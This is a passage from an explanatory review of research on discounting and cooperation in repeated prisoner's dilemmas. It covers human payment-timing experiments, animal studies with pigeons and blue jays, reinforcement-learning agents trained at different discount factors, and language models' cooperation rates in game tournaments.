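Nearly everyone who experienced mutual cooperation had planned to continue it. Those who later changed their minds about money were much more likely to defect. This is the most direct evidence here that time inconsistency can break up cooperation, but carelessness could produce the same correlation, because a careless person may give different answers about money and also forget a plan. Kim also counts people as inconsistent if they became more patient as the payment approached.

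The experiment could not show whether people abandon threats, because only 27 people in this group had cooperated with a partner who defected, too few to detect a relationship. Carrying out the threat would also have been easy, since defecting always paid more in the current round.

People with a lower β or δ were more likely to leave the experiment early, even though they lost a $3 bonus. This suggests that the money choices measured something relevant to behaviour over several weeks. It also means that the later rounds included fewer of the impatient people who the theory predicts will defect.

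### Changing when people are paid

Patient and impatient people may differ in other ways that could explain a correlation. In a second experiment, Kim assigned 226 students at Brown University to different payment schedules. Each student played 20 games in a single session, and Kim paid them for one game chosen at random. One group received the first round's earnings that day, then each later round's earnings at one-week intervals. A second group had the same schedule but with one-month intervals. A third group was also paid monthly, but starting a month after the session, so no payment was immediate.

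| Payment schedule | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, last game | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, starting today | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Monthly, starting today | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| Monthly, starting in a month | 79% | 90% | 83% |

In the first game, the differences in cooperation were not significant. By the last game, students with weekly payments cooperated more than those with monthly payments, and delaying the first monthly payment also raised cooperation. Kim's later version of this experiment, published as *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (2023), also reports more cooperation under weekly than monthly payments. Random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence that time preferences affect cooperation than a correlation would be, but the size of the effects is hard to explain by discounting alone.

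The students' average discount factor was 0.902 over a week and 0.873 over a month. Mutual cooperation paid $4 each, mutual defection $2, a lone defector $5 and a lone cooperator $1, and each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. The average student in either group was patient enough to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner. If the partner might instead always defect, cooperating was worthwhile when the chance of facing grim trigger was at least 24% under weekly payments and 26% under monthly ones, a small difference compared with the 12-point difference in cooperation.

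The effect of delaying the first payment is even harder to attribute to the students' own present bias. Their average β was close to 1, with about a third present-biased and a quarter future-biased. In addition, β predicted cooperation only in the group whose first payment was delayed, where it should have mattered least.

Kim suggests the payment schedules may also have changed what students believed about each other. A student who expects a partner to be tempted by money today may defect out of distrust, and delaying the first payment removes that reason for distrust. Monthly payments may also have seemed less certain to arrive, which would lower their value even to someone who did not mind waiting.

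The schedules did not clearly change how students punished defection. Kim estimates that tit-for-tat was the most common strategy in every group, used by about half of the students, while about a quarter used grim trigger. Tit-for-tat's popularity is not surprising, because it deters a single defection in this game at the average monthly discount factor as long as β is above about 0.51. Most students therefore did not need a harsher punishment.

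Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, measured beliefs directly in a game where each member of a group divides money between a private account and a common fund that benefits everyone. They paid out each account either the next day or a year later. Delaying only the common fund cut contributions by about half compared with paying out both accounts the next day, and delaying only the private account raised them by about 70%.

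Purely selfish players would contribute nothing in the first two cases, so discounting can't explain the fall in contributions unless people also care about others or about fairness. Contributions fell partly because, when the benefits were delayed, people expected others to contribute less and became less willing to match any given contribution by the rest of the group. The effects of delay were larger among people who were impatient in separate choices about money, which also contributed to the fall.

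In a second study, Kölle and Lauer varied how much the common fund paid. When its benefits came a year later, they had to raise its return by 92% to restore contributions to their earlier level. A payoff a year away therefore counted for about half as much as one the next day. They describe this as a discount rate of about 50% a year, compared with about 30% in typical studies of individual choice. Distrust also reduced contributions, so the figure does not measure impatience alone.

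Delaying both accounts by a year did not change contributions. This fits exponential discounting but doesn't rule out present bias, because even the earlier payments came the next day. Kim's first two groups received some money on the day they played, so his experiment was more likely to detect a preference for immediate rewards.

Shorter delays can also reduce cooperation. Kölle and Lauer cite an experiment by Deck and Jahedi in which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 63% to 45% when its benefits were delayed by two weeks. In a group game studied by Jacquet and colleagues, cooperation was 23% lower when the benefits came after seven weeks instead of the next day.

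In *Temporal Dynamics of Cooperation*, Locey and Rachlin (2012) varied how quickly a tit-for-tat computer replied to participants' choices. Half of the participants had a long wait before the computer's reply and a short wait between that reply and their next choice. The other half had a short wait before the reply and a long wait after it. People cooperated more when the reply came sooner.

Locey and Rachlin interpret this as people discounting the partner's rewards and punishments, and suggest that responding faster may work as well as responding more harshly. But a quick reply also makes it easier for people to notice that their own choice caused it, so they might have learned the computer's strategy sooner even if they discounted nothing over such short intervals.

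### Pigeons and blue jays

Short delays are a more plausible obstacle to cooperation in animals than in people, because animals can discount food steeply within seconds. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon* (Green, Price and Hamburger, 1995), pigeons played repeated games by pecking coloured keys. They generally defected against both a computer that chose at random and one that used tit-for-tat. Defection is the best response to random play, but against tit-for-tat it gives up larger rewards later.

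Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether discounting was the reason. They put 16 blue jays into eight pairs. In each pair, one bird chose freely by hopping to one of two perches, while the experimenters programmed the other bird's moves to follow either tit-for-tat or constant defection.

The free bird got four food pellets for mutual cooperation, two for mutual defection, six for defecting alone and none for cooperating alone. Each payoff is double that of the running game, plus two pellets. As in that game, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is therefore worthwhile only if food on the next play keeps at least half its value. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that the first second of delay can reduce the value of food to an animal by up to half.

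To reduce discounting, the experimenters sometimes delivered the pellets into a transparent box that opened only after each block of four plays. If a bird defected on one of the first three plays, the two pellets it gained and the four it lost on the next play would both affect the same delivery, so delay no longer favoured defection. Delay could still favour defection on the fourth play, because the loss came in the next block.

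Each bird first learned to cooperate under payoffs that favoured cooperation. The experimenters then switched to the prisoner's dilemma and recorded about 1,000 free choices in each condition.

| Partner's strategy | Food after every play | Food after every fourth play |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Cooperation fell towards zero | Cooperation fell towards zero |
| Tit-for-tat | Three birds kept cooperating, five increasingly defected | Cooperation stayed high |

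Holding back the food increased cooperation only when the partner reciprocated. The theory predicts this, since even a patient bird gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects. The result also makes it unlikely that the delay simply made the birds less interested in defecting.

The main change when food came after every fourth play was that the birds were much more likely to cooperate again after defecting. They also cooperated about half the time after a partner had defected, which made them more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Delivering the food from four plays together had removed most of the delay between the food a bird gave up by cooperating again and the food it gained as a result.

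The sample was small, but every bird went through all four conditions in random order, so differences between individuals cannot explain the result. A preliminary experiment also confirmed that holding back the food reduced discounting. Still, seeing the pellets from several plays together might have helped the birds learn which choices earned the most food overall. Stephens and colleagues note that stable cooperation required a special apparatus, so the experiment is better evidence about why animals defect in laboratory games than about how they cooperate in the wild.

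## How learning agents with different horizons behave in repeated dilemmas

To study how patience affects cooperation, experimenters can set a learning agent's discount factor γ directly and train otherwise identical agents at different values, whereas with people they have to measure patience or change the timing of payments. In these experiments, a higher γ makes some learners more cooperative and others more aggressive, depending on what defection leads to.

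Almost all of this work uses exponential discounting. No published experiment appears to have trained agents with hyperbolic, β–δ or multi-horizon values to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, public goods game or common-pool game. Fedus and colleagues trained their hyperbolic agent alone, and the β–δ algorithms described earlier also involve only a single agent and its later selves.

An experiment could test whether present bias matters in training as theory predicts. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3, and the partner plays win-stay, lose-shift. Defecting once gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. A learner with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 values that loss at 0.9, so it should learn to defect. An exponential learner with the same effective discount factor, about 0.82, values the loss at 1.64 and should learn to cooperate.

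### When defection damages a shared environment

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, added the risk of environmental collapse to a public goods game. Each player gains by not contributing, but this makes a collapse more likely. They calculated when players who care enough about the future should cooperate out of self-interest, without any threat of punishment from the others. For this to happen in large groups, a collapse must reduce each player's payoff by at least a certain amount, which does not depend on how productive the public good is.

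A later article, *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025), shows how γ affects learning in a two-agent version. Each defector raises the chance of collapse at each step by 0.1. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. At γ = 0.7, the losses from a collapse that starts in the next step have a present value of about 11, so defecting adds an expected loss of 1.1. At γ = 0.85, the figures are about 27 and 2.7.

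The researchers modelled learning with equations that average out chance, and started from 250 random pairs of policies at each value of γ. Below 0.7, the agents always ended up defecting, and above 0.85 they always ended up cooperating. Between those values, the result depended on their starting policies. Learning was also slower in this range, taking about ten times as long around 0.75 as at high values of γ.

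An agent's earlier discount factors can matter too. In an experiment that slowly raised γ during training, the agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When γ was lowered again, they kept cooperating until it reached 0.7. A pair of agents with a γ of 0.75 could therefore defect or cooperate, depending on whether γ had risen or fallen to that value.

Larger groups need more patience because each member has less influence on the environment. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact condition for stable cooperation in a similar game. In the paper's example, the group's contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in a good environment and 1.2 in a degraded one. By this condition, cooperation is stable in groups of three if γ is at least 0.625 and in groups of four if it is above 0.75. In groups of five, no value of γ is high enough.

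Even patient agents can stop cooperating as a known end approaches. In simulations of people harvesting a shared resource, *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* found that the resource soon collapsed when users ignored the future. Users who gave the future more weight cooperated for longer, but their cooperation broke down towards the end, when there was little future harvest left to protect.

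### When defection is an investment

Patience had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two video-game-like worlds, where they had to learn the long sequences of movements needed to cooperate or defect. Each agent had its own neural network and treated the other as part of the environment.

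In one game, Gathering, the agents collect apples, which grow back after a while. They can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove an agent for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, but removing it leaves more apples for the attacker. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues counted firing the beam as defection in Gathering and hunting alone as defection in Wolfpack.

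More patient agents, those with a higher γ, defected more readily in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happened in Gathering because attacking pays off only later, when the attacker can collect apples without competition. An impatient agent has less reason to spend time aiming. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack. The researchers do not explain the effect of patience in Wolfpack.

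These results are compatible with the theory of repeated games. In the running game, defection is rewarded immediately and the losses come later, whereas in Gathering an agent has to attack first and is rewarded later. The agents also chose their actions only from what they could currently see and did not remember each other's earlier behavior. They could not follow a strategy such as grim trigger, so patience was unlikely to support cooperation through the threat of punishment.

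### Why learners may miss a cooperative equilibrium

If both learners in the running game have a γ of at least 1/2 and follow grim trigger, neither would gain by deviating from it. But they first have to learn grim trigger, usually starting from estimates unrelated to any strategy.

Early in training, both learners choose more or less at random, so neither punishes defection. Defecting therefore gains 1 and loses nothing later, whatever γ is, and both tend to learn to defect. After that, a learner that tries cooperating usually meets a defector and loses 1. Cooperation would be worthwhile if the partner reciprocated, but the partner has had no incentive to learn to do so.

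Geng and colleagues worked out which strategies can survive learning when each agent remembers only the last round. Their agents use Q-learning and sometimes explore by acting at random. The researchers call a strategy stable if each action it prescribes is strictly better than the alternative, given how both agents will act afterwards. They found two stable cooperative strategies, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. The table gives the discount factor each requires when cooperating costs 1 and exploration is rare.

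| Benefit to the partner | Grim trigger is stable if γ is above | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (running game) | 0.50 | no value is enough |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Tit-for-tat is not on the list because two learners would not both keep using it. A patient learner facing tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating, even after its partner has defected. It therefore stops punishing defection, so its partner can defect without losing anything.

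With grim trigger, exploration does the same damage as the accidental defections discussed earlier. Suppose both agents in the running game have learned grim trigger but choose at random in 1% of rounds, so each makes the wrong choice in 0.5% of them. Cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average before one of them defects by accident. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average. The agents would spend only about 0.25% of their time cooperating, however patient they were.

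Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger can even become unstable when agents are very patient (high γ) and rarely explore. In the game where cooperating gives the partner 5, with the same exploration rate, an agent that cooperates during the punishment gives up 1 for a 0.5% chance that its partner also cooperates by accident. At γ = 0.9, restarting cooperation is worth about 38, so this chance is worth only 0.17 and the agent keeps punishing. At γ = 0.999, restarting is worth about 660 and the chance is worth 3.3, so the agent prefers to cooperate and no longer follows grim trigger.

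Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster, after a single round of mutual defection. In simulations with a benefit of 5 and γ = 0.999, agents that initially defected in every situation learned this strategy. The strategy fails in the running game, so agents with such short memories have no similarly robust way to cooperate there.

Constant defection is also stable at every γ, so agents need some luck to escape it. Geng and colleagues found that this luck can come from learning from small samples. An agent that updates its estimates after a few rounds sometimes overestimates the value of cooperation, and if its partner does too, both may start cooperating. They tested this in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Agents escaped defection faster when they learned from smaller batches of experience, while large batches kept them defecting because their estimates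 were more accurate.

The effect of the discount factor γ also depends on the learning rate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations of two learners in a prisoner's dilemma, in which these two settings together determined whether the agents cooperated a lot, a little or not at all. Learning can also take too long to be useful. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) compared agents that reduced their exploration at different speeds. After a million rounds, an agent that had not settled on a single strategy had earned about 17% more in total than one that slowly found the best strategy.

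Agents may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to future rewards. Geng and colleagues show that two learners in a one-shot version of the running game can cooperate most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates and explore in less than about 29% of rounds. Defection still gives a higher reward, but the agents explore too little to correct their estimates. An experimenter who sees learners cooperate should therefore check whether they stop when γ falls or when exploration increases.

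Learners that choose between whole strategies avoid some of these problems. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues rewarded each strategy with its long-run average payoff against the current population. The agents moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat and then to a more forgiving version of it. They then kept changing strategies but almost always cooperated. This process is more like a programmer comparing finished agents than one agent learning during play.

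### Language models told the chance of another round

Language models do not need to learn reciprocity by trial and error, because their prompts can include the rules and their training data contains many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters can therefore tell a model how likely another round is and see whether its play changes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models from Google and OpenAI played alongside ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases. It started with two copies of every player, and players that scored well in one phase became more common in the next. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round and the match history. It then explained its reasoning and chose a move.

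Players received 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector received 5 and a lone cooperator 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
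| 10% | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 2% | 96% |

The Gemini models cooperated less when matches were likely to be shorter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the chance of another round fell below the threshold. The OpenAI models hardly responded to match length. GPT-4o mini cooperated more often in the shortest matches, but possibly only because most of its moves there were opening moves, which gave it fewer occasions to retaliate. It had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase.

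To find out whether the models considered the horizon, Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, 146 of 148 explanations from Gemini mentioned the horizon, as did 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. Across the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini models cooperated in 63% of moves when they mentioned the horizon and in 82% when they did not. OpenAI models cooperated in 82% of moves when they mentioned it and in 78% when they did not.

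One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, but concluded that cooperating could still build trust if it continued. A model can therefore mention the horizon without giving it the right weight. The explanations also do not prove what caused the moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of opponents changed too, so some of the differences in cooperation may reflect which opponents the models faced.

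*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in a version of an experiment that Dal Bó ran on people. The chance of another round was 0%, 50% or 75%, and grim trigger could deter defection only at 75%. The table compares people with the average of all six models and with three of them.

| Chance of another round | People | Six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
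|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 1% |

With a 75% chance of another round, the models' average cooperation rate matched the human rate, but only because some models nearly always cooperated and others nearly always defected. DeepSeek-R1's constant defection is not evidence of impatience, since mutual defection is an equilibrium at every horizon. Cooperation also depended on how the prompt described a one-round game. The models' average was 33% when the prompt gave a zero chance of another round, but 16% when it said there would be exactly one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 100% to 38% with the same change in wording.

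The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* responded more clearly to the horizon, but over a much wider range of discount factors. They could also gossip about each other, so an agent that defected could lose the help of future partners.

Newer models may also treat one-shot games differently. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in four dilemmas, including the running game with 1 added to every payoff. All six consistently defected when they played only once. They cooperated more when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but the effect was much weaker when partners changed each round, even though players could see their new partner's past behaviour. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected it to raise those payoffs.

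*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found almost the opposite with a different set of models. People cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 29% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%), although cooperation is less likely to bring future benefits when partners change.
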